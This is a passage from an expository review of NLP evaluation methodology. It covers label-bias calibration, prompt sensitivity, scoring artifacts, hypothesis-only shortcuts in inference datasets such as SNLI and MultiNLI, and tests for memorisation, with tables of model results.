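These repairs changed scores read from the model in a single step. Guo and Yuan also applied the contextual correction while the diffusion models were generating their answers. It repaired only four of 96 cases, though some of the 96 needed no repair. In one case, it did harm by reducing the share of "safe" answers from 60% to 23%. They therefore regard batch calibration as a way to locate a bias and don't recommend it as a fix for a model in use.

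### The model as used and the model corrected

Bhatt and Ivanova argue that correcting for label bias allows a fairer comparison of abilities, because it can uncover performance that a label preference had hidden. Zhao and colleagues likewise warned that studies that use uncorrected prompts may underestimate models. If correction doesn't change accuracy, the tester learns that label bias wasn't the main problem and can look for another cause.

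The objection to calibration is that users don't receive corrected answers. If a chatbot says Yes to nearly every question about whether a contract clause permits something, it doesn't help the user that Yes was slightly less probable for the clauses that don't. Batch calibration also needs other items to average over, and a user with one question has none. But a developer can build a correction into a product, for example by storing the priors for a fixed prompt and type of question, as Bhatt and Ivanova suggest. The corrected score then measures how the product performs, if the developer tests it with the same priors.

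Scores before and after correction can support opposite conclusions about the same pair of models. On bAbI, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B trailed the tuned version by 27.6 points before correction, but after RBCorr the base version scored 87.9% and the tuned version 88.7%. Someone choosing a model to answer questions about stories should use the uncorrected scores, because the tuned version is much more useful without correction. But tuning probably didn't teach the model to understand the stories. The scores the base model gave to statements already separated most of the true ones from the false ones, and tuning mainly moved its answers to the right side of the cut-off.

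A tester should report both scores whenever the correction changes the accuracy noticeably or reorders the models. The uncorrected score supports claims about what users will get, and the corrected score supports claims about what information the label probabilities contain. The tester should also report which items supplied the prior, whether their labels were used, and how many answers changed in each direction. The tester should choose the correction method before seeing the results, or on separate items, because picking the best of several afterwards would inflate the score. If the service provides no label probabilities, the uncorrected score may be the only one available, and a low score then doesn't show whether the model missed the meaning or was biased toward the wrong word.

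## Dependence on the wording of the question

A model's score can change when the tester rewords the question but keeps the same test items. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. It has several causes, which a table of scores doesn't distinguish. The model may misread or ignore a clear instruction. The instruction may not fully specify the task, so the model does something sensible that the tester didn't intend. Or the model may answer correctly in words that the scoring rule doesn't recognise.

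Suppose a test includes the sentence "Some of the guests left":

- **Misreading.** The prompt asks whether it must be true that some guests stayed. The right answer is No, because everyone may have left. A model that answers Yes may have overlooked "must".
- **Open task.** The prompt asks, "Does this mean that some guests stayed?" Yes is now a fair answer too, because a speaker who says "some" usually implies "not all".
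- **Scoring.** The model replies "Not necessarily", but the scoring program accepts only the word No.

Only misreading is a failure to understand the question.

### How far scores can move

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, wrote 550 zero-shot prompts that varied the grammar or replaced words with synonyms. They tested five open models on sentiment, question answering and inference. On CB, an inference test, OPT 30B averaged 46.8% when the instruction was a statement and 59.3% when it was a question. Its instruction-tuned version did better with statements, averaging 79.7% against 75.5% with questions. None of prompt length, word frequency or predictability explained how well a prompt worked.

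Some of these prompts differ in meaning, though. On film reviews, OPT 30B scored 82.3% with "may" and 66.0% with "might", but "May you find this movie review positive?" sounds like a wish. Leidinger and colleagues also took the most likely label as the answer, even if its probability was low. All three causes could therefore have contributed to the swings.

Rewording the question can also change which model scores higher. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking.

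### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

If a model uses an instruction to work out the task, a bad instruction should lower its score. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this on natural language inference with more than 30 templates. Good templates used wording like "Are we justified in saying that…?" Misleading ones described another task, such as judging whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant ones put an unrelated remark between the premise and hypothesis, and empty ones added no text.

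Most of the experiments gave the models solved examples. Some models were fine-tuned on 4 to 256 examples, while GPT-3 was given 16 in its prompt. In all eight models, irrelevant templates worked about as well as good ones. Misleading templates significantly lowered accuracy in six of the eight, but which kind of misleading template did so varied by model. Empty templates usually did much worse, so the models weren't ignoring the added text.

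The label words mattered more than the instruction. After 32 examples, the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small model, was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant entailment than when "no" did. A misleading template with "yes" and "no" as labels often beat a good template with "cat" and "dog".

The zero-shot evidence was mixed. Most models scored barely above chance without examples, so their results could not show whether they had understood the instruction. The exceptions were the T0 models, which developers had tuned on many instructions but not on inference. The table shows whether good templates did significantly better than the others:

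| Model | Better than a misleading but related task | Better than an unrelated task | Better than an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3 billion parameters | No | No | No |
| T0, 11 billion parameters | No | Yes | Yes |
| T0++, 11 billion parameters, more training tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even T0++ did surprisingly well with some bad instructions. It scored 78% on inference when the prompt asked whether the second sentence was grammatically correct, the same as with a good instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the instruction would have answered Yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% when the prompt contained a remark about how annoying inflections are. Webson and Pavlick doubted that a person could do as well with that prompt.

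### People given the same instructions

Two years later, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, checked that assumption. They collected 597 responses from online workers and excluded 93 participants who finished too quickly. Each person judged one test item before seeing any others, so earlier items couldn't reveal the task.

For the misleading instructions, the researchers chose items on which following the instruction and judging entailment gave opposite answers. In one item, the text says that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe, and the next sentence calls a female rabbit a buck. The instruction asks whether the text and the sentence share many similar words. The answer to that is Yes, but the answer to the inference question is No, so a single reply shows which task the person or model performed.

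People mostly ignored irrelevant remarks and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. With the remark about inflections, they scored 79% on inference, compared with 83% for T0++ and Flan-T5, 75% for GPT-4 and 67% for GPT-3.5. Doing well despite an irrelevant remark is therefore no evidence that a model reads instructions differently from people.

When given misleading instructions, people did what the prompt asked, whereas T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to judge entailment anyway. GPT-4 was closer to people overall, but its behaviour varied. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people never gave the entailment answer, while GPT-4 gave it every time. Each misleading prompt had only five items, so the results for individual prompts are rough.

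A small pilot with students also weakens the argument from learning speed. One student had to judge paraphrases but received feedback based on entailment, and soon worked out the real task. People can therefore also learn quickly under a misleading instruction. Another student, who had to judge grammar and received no feedback, began to count a sentence's accuracy as part of its grammar.

The remaining part of the original criticism is that several models performed a familiar task when the prompt clearly specified another. A tester can check for this by asking two questions about the same pair of sentences. For "Nadia failed to open the safe" and "Nadia opened the safe", the answer is No if the question is whether the first entails the second, and Yes if it is whether both mention a safe. A model that answers No to both questions may be judging entailment each time, or it may just be biased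 toward answering No. Adding pairs with the opposite answers would separate these explanations.

### Instructions that leave the task open

Many studies of prompt sensitivity use prompts in the style of the original GPT-3 paper, which show the text and a cue for the answer but never state the task. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared ten such minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and listed the labels. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models on film reviews, news topics and MMLU exam questions. The table gives examples of average accuracy without solved examples, in per cent, with the standard deviation across the ten prompts in brackets. The answer is the likeliest label:

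| Model and test | Minimal prompts | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base, film reviews | 69.2 (7.3) | 85.4 (4.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base, MMLU | 43.6 (14.4) | 57.0 (0.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned, MMLU | 51.2 (20.7) | 68.9 (0.7) |
| Llama 2 13B, base, news topics | 60.5 (7.6) | 49.4 (3.8) |
| Llama 2 13B, tuned, news topics | 61.6 (3.8) | 70.4 (1.3) |

On MMLU, full instructions removed nearly all the variation between prompts for Llama 3.1. But they lowered the accuracy of all three base models on news topics, so clearer instructions don't always help a model that hasn't been trained to follow them.

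With minimal prompts, models often assign almost no probability to the labels. For the base version of Llama 3.1 on news topics, the total probability of the four labels averaged about 0.0006, against 0.32 with full instructions. Pecher and colleagues argue that decisions based on such tiny values are more or less random, but this can't fully account for the results, because the minimal prompts gave the more accurate answers on this test. Labels can still be ranked correctly when all of them are improbable. However, when the same model had to write its answers about film reviews, it scored 4.1% with minimal prompts and 72.7% with full instructions. With minimal prompts, it usually continued the text without naming a label.

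Solved examples can make up for a missing instruction. For the tuned Llama 3.1 on MMLU, adding two examples per label to minimal prompts raised accuracy from 51.2% to 66.7% and cut the standard deviation from 20.7 to 2.4 points. Calibration with an empty input left both figures nearly unchanged, since it can remove a preference for certain answers but adds no information about the task.

The models' middle layers often contained the information needed for the answer even when the output was wrong. Simple classifiers trained on those layers did nearly as well with minimal prompts as with full instructions. The study included no inference tests and no model with more than 13 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much of the sensitivity to wording in tests of interpretation comes from open instructions.

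*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) found that, among 132,000 prompt variants, those that worked well also gave steadier results and tended to use precise technical terms and explicit instructions. The link between high scores and steadiness may be partly arithmetic, because scores near the maximum have little room to vary. In a test of interpretation, being explicit includes stating whether the model should accept only what must be true or also what a speaker would normally imply.

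### Right answers marked wrong

A model may answer a reworded question correctly but in a different form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from scoring. They gave seven instruction-tuned models six benchmarks, each with twelve templates. They scored the answers by label probabilities or fixed matching rules where possible, and then had a language model judge whether each written reply matched the correct answer.

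Gemma 2 9B shows the largest contrast. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when scored by label probability, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When scored by the judge, its accuracy averaged about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

The ranking of models also became steadier. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and averaged the rank correlations between all pairs of templates, where 1 means the same ranking every time. These are the results for the four open models:

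| Test | Label probabilities | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On multiple-choice questions, this comparison both replaces label probabilities with written answers and adds a flexible judge, so it can't show which change helped more. Flexible judging doesn't require a language model, though. On MATH, a program that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions gave a rank correlation of 0.96 across all seven models, the same as the language-model judge. Human markers also largely agreed with that judge.

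Better scoring removed most of the variation in the averages, but whether a model answered a particular question correctly still sometimes depended on the wording. People marked a model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same verdict under every template, so the verdict changed with the wording for about one question in seven. On GPQA, only 52% got the same verdict every time. Random sampling doesn't explain these changes, because the models always chose their most likely next token.

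### Changes inside the model

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that all 50 open models they tested were sensitive to the prompt, even though the meaning of the instruction stayed the same. The main templates differed only in details such as capital letters and separators.

They measured how combinations of words in a question contribute to the log-odds of the right answer. For example, "green" and "hand" together can mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. To measure that joint effect, they mask the other words and compare four scores:

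joint effect = score with both words − score with "green" only − score with "hand" only + score with neither

If the scores were 2.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the joint effect would be 1.6. Larger combinations use the same principle. The researchers then compare each sizeable effect under two templates:

change = |effect 1 − effect 2| / average of |effect 1| and |effect 2|

The result is 0 if the effect stays the same and 2, the maximum, if it reverses. The averages ranged from 1.27 for the tuned version of Qwen2.5 72B to 1.75 for Mistral 7B. Most of the effects were unstable even when the model's answer didn't change. Sensitivity was lower in larger models, in instruction-tuned models and when prompts included solved examples. Follow-up tests with paraphrased instructions showed the same pattern.

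These results are compatible with those of Hua and colleagues, because a model can reach the same written answer through different internal effects. The measure is also based on relative change, so an effect that falls from 0.12 to 0.04 scores 1.0 even if it barely influences the answer. However, Qin and colleagues found that models with higher scores tended to answer less consistently across templates. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) also treats sensitivity as a property of the model and explains it mathematically by approximating how small changes to the input affect the output.

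### Reporting results over several wordings

A score from one wording may not hold for another, and the best of several scores is usually too high. The average and standard deviation over several wordings are better, but they can miss changes in individual answers. In this invented example, a model answers four items under three wordings:

| Sentence | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
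| Nadia managed to open the safe. | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Omar remembered to lock the door. | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Lena failed to catch the train. | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Juan forgot to post the letter. | Right | Right | Right |

The model scores 75% under each of the three wordings, so its average and worst scores are both 75% and the standard deviation is 0. But it gets only one item in four right under all three wordings. A model that missed only Lena's sentence under every wording would have the same three statistics, but it would get three items in four right under all three wordings.

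A tester should therefore report these figures together:

- **Average accuracy** over all the wordings.
- **Spread**, as the standard deviation of the accuracies.
- **Worst case**, as the accuracy under the worst single wording.
- **Consistency per item**, as the share of items with the same verdict under every wording, and the share that are right under every wording.

Both shares of consistent items are useful because a model can be consistently wrong. The worst case and the shares can only fall or stay the same as the tester adds wordings, so the report should include the number of wordings. As with reordered options, it should also include how often answers change when the tester repeats an identical prompt.

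A model's score under the worst wording can be far below its average. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B, whose worst score was 9.38%. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a benchmark that rewords individual requests. Even strong models did much worse on it under the worst wording. The worst wording was often unpredictable, so a tester can't rely on avoiding it.

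### Repeats and close variants

The strongest current models still make occasional mistakes on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and each got at least one right answer in every group. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

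This drop doesn't measure sensitivity to wording alone. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants can also change the objects or the layout. 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one model had failed during development, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions.

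Repetition alone would also lower the score. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four answers right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). To isolate the effect of wording, a tester would need to compare four tries at one wording with one try at each of four wordings that mean the same thing.

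## Clues that allow right answers without interpretation

A model can answer an item correctly without working out what the sentences mean if the item contains another clue to the answer. Researchers call such a clue a shortcut. The best-known example comes from natural language inference tests, where people who write hypotheses often create a contradiction by adding "not", "no" or "nobody". A model that answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains a negation will therefore often be right, regardless of the premise.

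This invented model relies only on that clue:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Right answer | P(contradiction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia opened the safe. | Nadia did not open the safe. | Contradiction | 0.90 |
| Nadia failed to open the safe. | Nadia did not open the safe. | Entailment | 0.90 |
| Nadia managed to open the safe. | Nadia opened the safe. | Entailment | 0.10 |
| Nadia failed to open the safe. | Nadia opened the safe. | Contradiction | 0.10 |

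The model scores 50% here, but on a test made up only of items like the first and third it would score 100%.

Calibration cannot remove this shortcut. The average probability of contradiction is 0.50, so batch calibration finds no bias and changes nothing. Moving the cut-off doesn't help either, because the first two items have the same score and so always get the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. The same is true of the last two. Unlike a label preference, this clue raises the score of some items and lowers that of others, as real evidence does. Task calibration, which also runs the model on the hypothesis alone, can discount a clue in the hypothesis, but it can't make the model interpret the premise.

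### Answers from half an item

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) traced such clues to the way researchers had collected SNLI and MultiNLI. Crowd workers saw a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. To save effort, they fell into habits. For example, when a premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men, the entailed hypothesis was vaguer ("at least three people"), the neutral one added a purpose ("to help provide for her family"), and the contradiction added "not". The SNLI instructions probably encouraged some of these habits, because their sample entailment contained "animals" and "outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became typical of entailments.

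To measure how much these habits reveal about the right answer, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting program on the hypotheses alone, which is called a hypothesis-only baseline. It got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI right, while always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%. In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues tried the method on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), and it beat always choosing the most common label on six. On one of them, the baseline scored 86.6%, well above the best published result for a system given both sentences.

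Deleting the items that the baseline solves does not reliably remove such clues. If a test builder removes every contradiction containing "no", the word appears only in entailments and neutral items and becomes a clue to those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels.

A high hypothesis-only score shows that a model could ignore the premise, but the model may still use it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took SNLI items that simple classifiers had solved, often from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premises so that the right answer changed. In one item, a girl walking an ox in a green field became a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, so "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" changed from a contradiction to an entailment. RoBERTa, trained on the original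 SNLI, got 76% to 90% of the edited items right for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when neutral items became entailments. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) tested more tasks, including few-shot prompting, and found that some models rely on partial inputs, depending on the task and the data.

A low hypothesis-only score doesn't prove that a test is free of clues, because a clue may involve both the premise and the hypothesis. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. In one item, the extra word "camera" was enough for the model to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, probably because children near a camera in SNLI's captions are usually smiling.

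### Damaged sentences

Another way to look for clues is to damage the sentences until people can hardly understand them. If a model still answers correctly, whatever remains must be enough to find the answer. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, removed all the nouns from MultiNLI, which left hypotheses such as "The third was a different from the first two." BERT, an older model trained on the intact items, still scored 69.8%, down from 83.7%.

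*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) shuffled the words in each item to make 100 scrambled versions. RoBERTa gave the right label to at least one version of 98.7% of MultiNLI items, compared with 90.6% accuracy on the intact items. The 98.7% figure overstates the problem, because even random guesses among three labels would almost always include a right answer in 100 tries. But the model wasn't guessing at random, and people struggled with the scrambled sentences.

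Good results on damaged items don't show which clue the model used, or whether it used one at all, because a model may recover the meaning of a scrambled text. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) found that models can often explain what a scrambled fixed expression means even when they can't restore its order. However, word order does affect the internal states of newer models. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared these states between different models. The similarity was 0.47 when both models got the same intact sentence, 0.44 when one got a paraphrase and 0.22 when one got the words in scrambled order.

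### Items that punish a shortcut

Testers who suspect that models use a particular shortcut can write adversarial items, for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models treat a hypothesis as entailed if all its words appear in the premise. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 items fit this rule and 261 break it, which encourages models to learn it. Their test, HANS, has 30,000 items, half of which break the rule. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".

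Four models trained on MultiNLI were nearly always right when the rule gave the right answer, but usually scored below 10% when it didn't. BERT missed every item in which the subject and object were swapped. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model trained in the ordinary way still had this problem, scoring 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on word-overlap items where the rule fails.

Overall accuracy on HANS can be hard to interpret for a zero-shot model. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a 530-billion-parameter model scored 51.6% without examples and 73.2% with them. The first score could come from the word-overlap shortcut, a preference for "entailment" or plain guessing, since all three give about 50%. Accuracy for each label would distinguish guessing from the other two, but separating those two requires items with little word overlap, which HANS lacks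 because every hypothesis reuses the premise's words. Adversarial items also detect only the shortcuts that their writers thought of.

### Freshly written items

A model may also answer a damaged item correctly because the original was in its training data. New items rule out this explanation, but they can contain new clues, especially if a language model writes them. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored 86% to 96% on the resulting items, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. Testers should therefore check model-written items for clues too.

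### Shortcuts or memorisation

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, combined several of these methods to find out why current models do well on damaged items. They tested eight language models, without examples in the main experiments, and compared them with RoBERTa trained on inference items. They used MultiNLI and ANLI. ANLI's builders tried to remove the usual clues by paying people to write hypotheses that would fool a strong model.

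Because the models start from different scores, the study measures the share of above-chance performance that each one keeps:

retained share = (score on damaged items − chance) / (score on intact items − chance)

RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MultiNLI items and 72.8% on items with the nouns removed. Chance is 33.3%, so the model retained (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 39.5 / 54.5, or 72%, of its above-chance accuracy. A share of 100% would mean that removing the nouns had no effect on accuracy, and 0% would mean that accuracy fell to chance.

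These are the results without nouns, in per cent:

| Model | MultiNLI: intact accuracy | MultiNLI: share retained | ANLI: intact accuracy | ANLI: share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (trained on the task) | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
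| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. The two OLMo models kept almost the same share on MultiNLI, so size made little difference. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. That result comes from one model and 400 items per task, so it may not hold for reasoning models in general.

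Besides clues, another possible reason for the gap between the two tests is that ANLI hypotheses depend more on specific facts. Many ANLI premises are Wikipedia passages, and removing the numbers left the open models with 65% to 71% of their above-chance performance on ANLI, compared with 96% to 98% on MultiNLI.

When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MultiNLI items, up from 52% on intact ones. To correct for this label bias, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis centred the scores by subtracting each label's average score under each kind of damage, as batch calibration does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept only 22% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI by raw accuracy but 49% after centring, so much of its apparent loss was a shift towards one label. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 provided no label scores to centre, so their figures may be too low.

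### Did the models remember the items?

If memory explained the results, models should do better on damaged items whose text was in their training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier version of OLMo's public training data for exact 13-word matches. They found matches for the premises of 72% and 71% of items in the first two rounds of ANLI, but only 21% of items in MultiNLI. The models had therefore probably seen more of the source text for ANLI, yet damage hurt them more on that test. Long hypotheses were rare in the data for both tests.

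The study also compared items with and without a matching premise. Of 80 comparisons across the four open models, seven showed a reliable difference, compared with about four expected by chance, and the differences went in both directions. Two less direct signs of exposure, how well a model could guess a missing word and how probable it found an item's rarest tokens, didn't distinguish MultiNLI either.

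Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about intact items in *Lost in Inference*. They trained two models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training text contained. Overlap between that text and five inference tests had almost no effect on the scores. But both studies searched for exact wording, so they would have missed reworded duplicates of the kind that Spiesberger and colleagues found raised scores on reasoning tests.

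The evidence for shortcuts on MultiNLI itself is strong only for some models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a hypothesis-only classifier, then compared language models' results on the items it solved with their results on the rest. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 fewer points on the solved items than on the rest when they removed the nouns, and 18.1 fewer when they removed the premise. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8 followed the same pattern. The commercial models mostly did not, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 more points on the solved items without the nouns.

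### The same clues in unseen items

The most direct test used 368 items that no model could have seen. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. For most of these premises, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick wrote hypotheses in two styles, one following MultiNLI's instructions and examples and the other avoiding its best-known clues. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those on which the labels agreed. This left 168 items in MultiNLI's style and 148 without its usual clues. The other 52 paired old and new versions of sentences from Wikipedia articles.

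The table gives accuracy on intact items and the share of above-chance performance that each model kept after damage, all in per cent. "With" and "without" refer to MultiNLI's usual clues:

| Model | Intact: with | Intact: without | No nouns: with | No nouns: without | Only nouns and verbs: with | Only nouns and verbs: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4 | 98.0 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
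| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2 | 94.6 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 100.0 | 97.3 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2 | 94.6 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8 | 98.0 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4 | 96.6 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2 | 93.2 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2 | 93.9 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the items with the usual clues. Memory can't explain this, because the items were new. Some of the gaps, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's four points, are small for a set of this size, but all are in the same direction. Within the MultiNLI-style items, the models also lost 11 to 28 fewer points on those that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the rest. This included the commercial models, and it is unclear why they hadn't shown the same pattern on MultiNLI itself.

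The pattern reversed when only nouns and verbs remained, which removed words like "not" and "never". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the reversal to the loss of the clues. The reversal is weaker evidence than the result without nouns, because negation is also part of a sentence's meaning. Without "not", "Nadia did not open the safe" seems to mean that she opened it, so a model that interprets sentences properly would also answer wrongly. In the MultiNLI-style set, 39% of the contradictions contained a negation, compared with none in the other set.

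### Why the fault lies in the benchmark

All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on intact items without the usual clues, so they could evidently draw the inferences without them. Their reliance on clues elsewhere therefore doesn't show that they can't interpret the sentences. Using whatever remains of a damaged item is also reasonable. Without its nouns, the hypothesis about the bamboo sticks becomes "A is not taking for any of her", and a person who had to label it might well guess "contradiction" too.

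A model that interprets both sentences gets a high score on MultiNLI, but a model that only follows clues can also do much better than chance. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model is doing either one.

The high scores on clue-free items also have limits. Most items had only one volunteer's label, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. Keeping only items whose labels agreed probably made the set easier. A few weak clues may remain, since a classifier trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses got 41.9% of the clue-free items right, somewhat above chance.

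Errors on MultiNLI can be misleading too. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 items that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. For one item, 31 of 100 people agreed with the model's supposedly wrong answer.

Models can also do well on damaged items because they already know the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical test that supplies passages of evidence. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the wording offered no obvious clue. Without the evidence, five language models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC, compared with 26% to 51% on MultiNLI without the premise. The models had probably learned the biomedical facts in training. A test of whether a model interprets a passage therefore needs a control without the passage, even if the questions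 contain no clues.

### Metaphors and surface features

Some features of a test make its items easier without revealing which answer is right. In July 2025, *Metaphor and Large Language Models* examined two such features, word overlap and sentence length. It tested seven open models on five inference datasets, then replaced each sentence containing a metaphor with a literal paraphrase. If metaphors were the main difficulty, the literal versions should have been easier.

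For the best model, Qwen2.5 72B, they were mostly harder. The table shows its accuracy in per cent on zero-shot Yes/No questions, and the average number of character changes needed to turn the premise into the hypothesis. Fewer changes mean that the sentences are more alike:

| Dataset | Accuracy: metaphor | Accuracy: literal | Changes: metaphor | Changes: literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 93.8 | 87.6 | 6 | 24 |
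| IMPLI | 94.6 | 87.0 | 12 | 35 |
| FLUTE | 86.7 | 87.6 | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 82.9 | 79.7 | 27 | 36 |
| Meta4XNLI | 89.1 | 87.1 | 101 | 108 |

Accuracy fell most on Figurative-NLI and IMPLI, where the paraphrases reduced the similarity between the sentences the most. The study concludes that overlap and length affect the models more than metaphor does. Figurative-NLI pairs "The company released him after many years of service" with one hypothesis containing "fired" and another containing "hired". Both hypotheses overlap equally with the premise, so overlap doesn't reveal the answer. But the model only has to compare one pair of words, which is much easier than interpreting a metaphor in ordinary text.

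The evidence for the broader conclusion is mixed. Meta4XNLI, which uses naturally written text, has by far the longest and least similar sentences, yet Qwen2.5 72B did better on it than on Fig-QA or FLUTE. The paraphrases also had faults, because a language model wrote them and the researchers kept the original answer key. One paraphrase changed Chanel's "muse" into a woman who "worked as a model". Working as a model doesn't entail being a muse, so a sensible answer counted as wrong under the original key. Other paraphrases still contained metaphors.

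Smaller models showed a different pattern on Fig-QA. All four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored higher on the literal versions than on the metaphors, by about 3 to 11 points, which suggests that metaphors made the task harder for them. But two of the four scored at or below chance on the metaphors, so a preference for one answer may have contributed to the difference.

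## From a score to a claim of understanding

A score on a test of interpretation describes a model's answers. A researcher needs further premises to conclude from a high score that the model understands language, or from a low one that it doesn't, and most of these premises are in dispute.

### From a high score to understanding

The argument for understanding goes roughly like this:

1. The model answered most of the items correctly.
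2. A preference for certain answers doesn't explain the score.
3. Clues in the items don't explain it either.
4. The model does equally well on new items and new wordings.
5. Anything that can do all this understands the sentences.

Bias can explain a score even when the model beats people. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared GPT and Llama 2 models with 1,907 people on tests of tracking what others think and know. Llama 2 outperformed people only on the test about faux pas, which are remarks that hurt someone without the speaker realising it. Follow-up tests that varied how likely it was that the speaker knew showed that this advantage was illusory. The model may have tended to say that people didn't know things. Minimal pairs and balanced answers can expose such a tendency only if the tester varies the right feature.

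The premise about clues can also be tested. For example, the models in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study did well even on new items without the usual clues.

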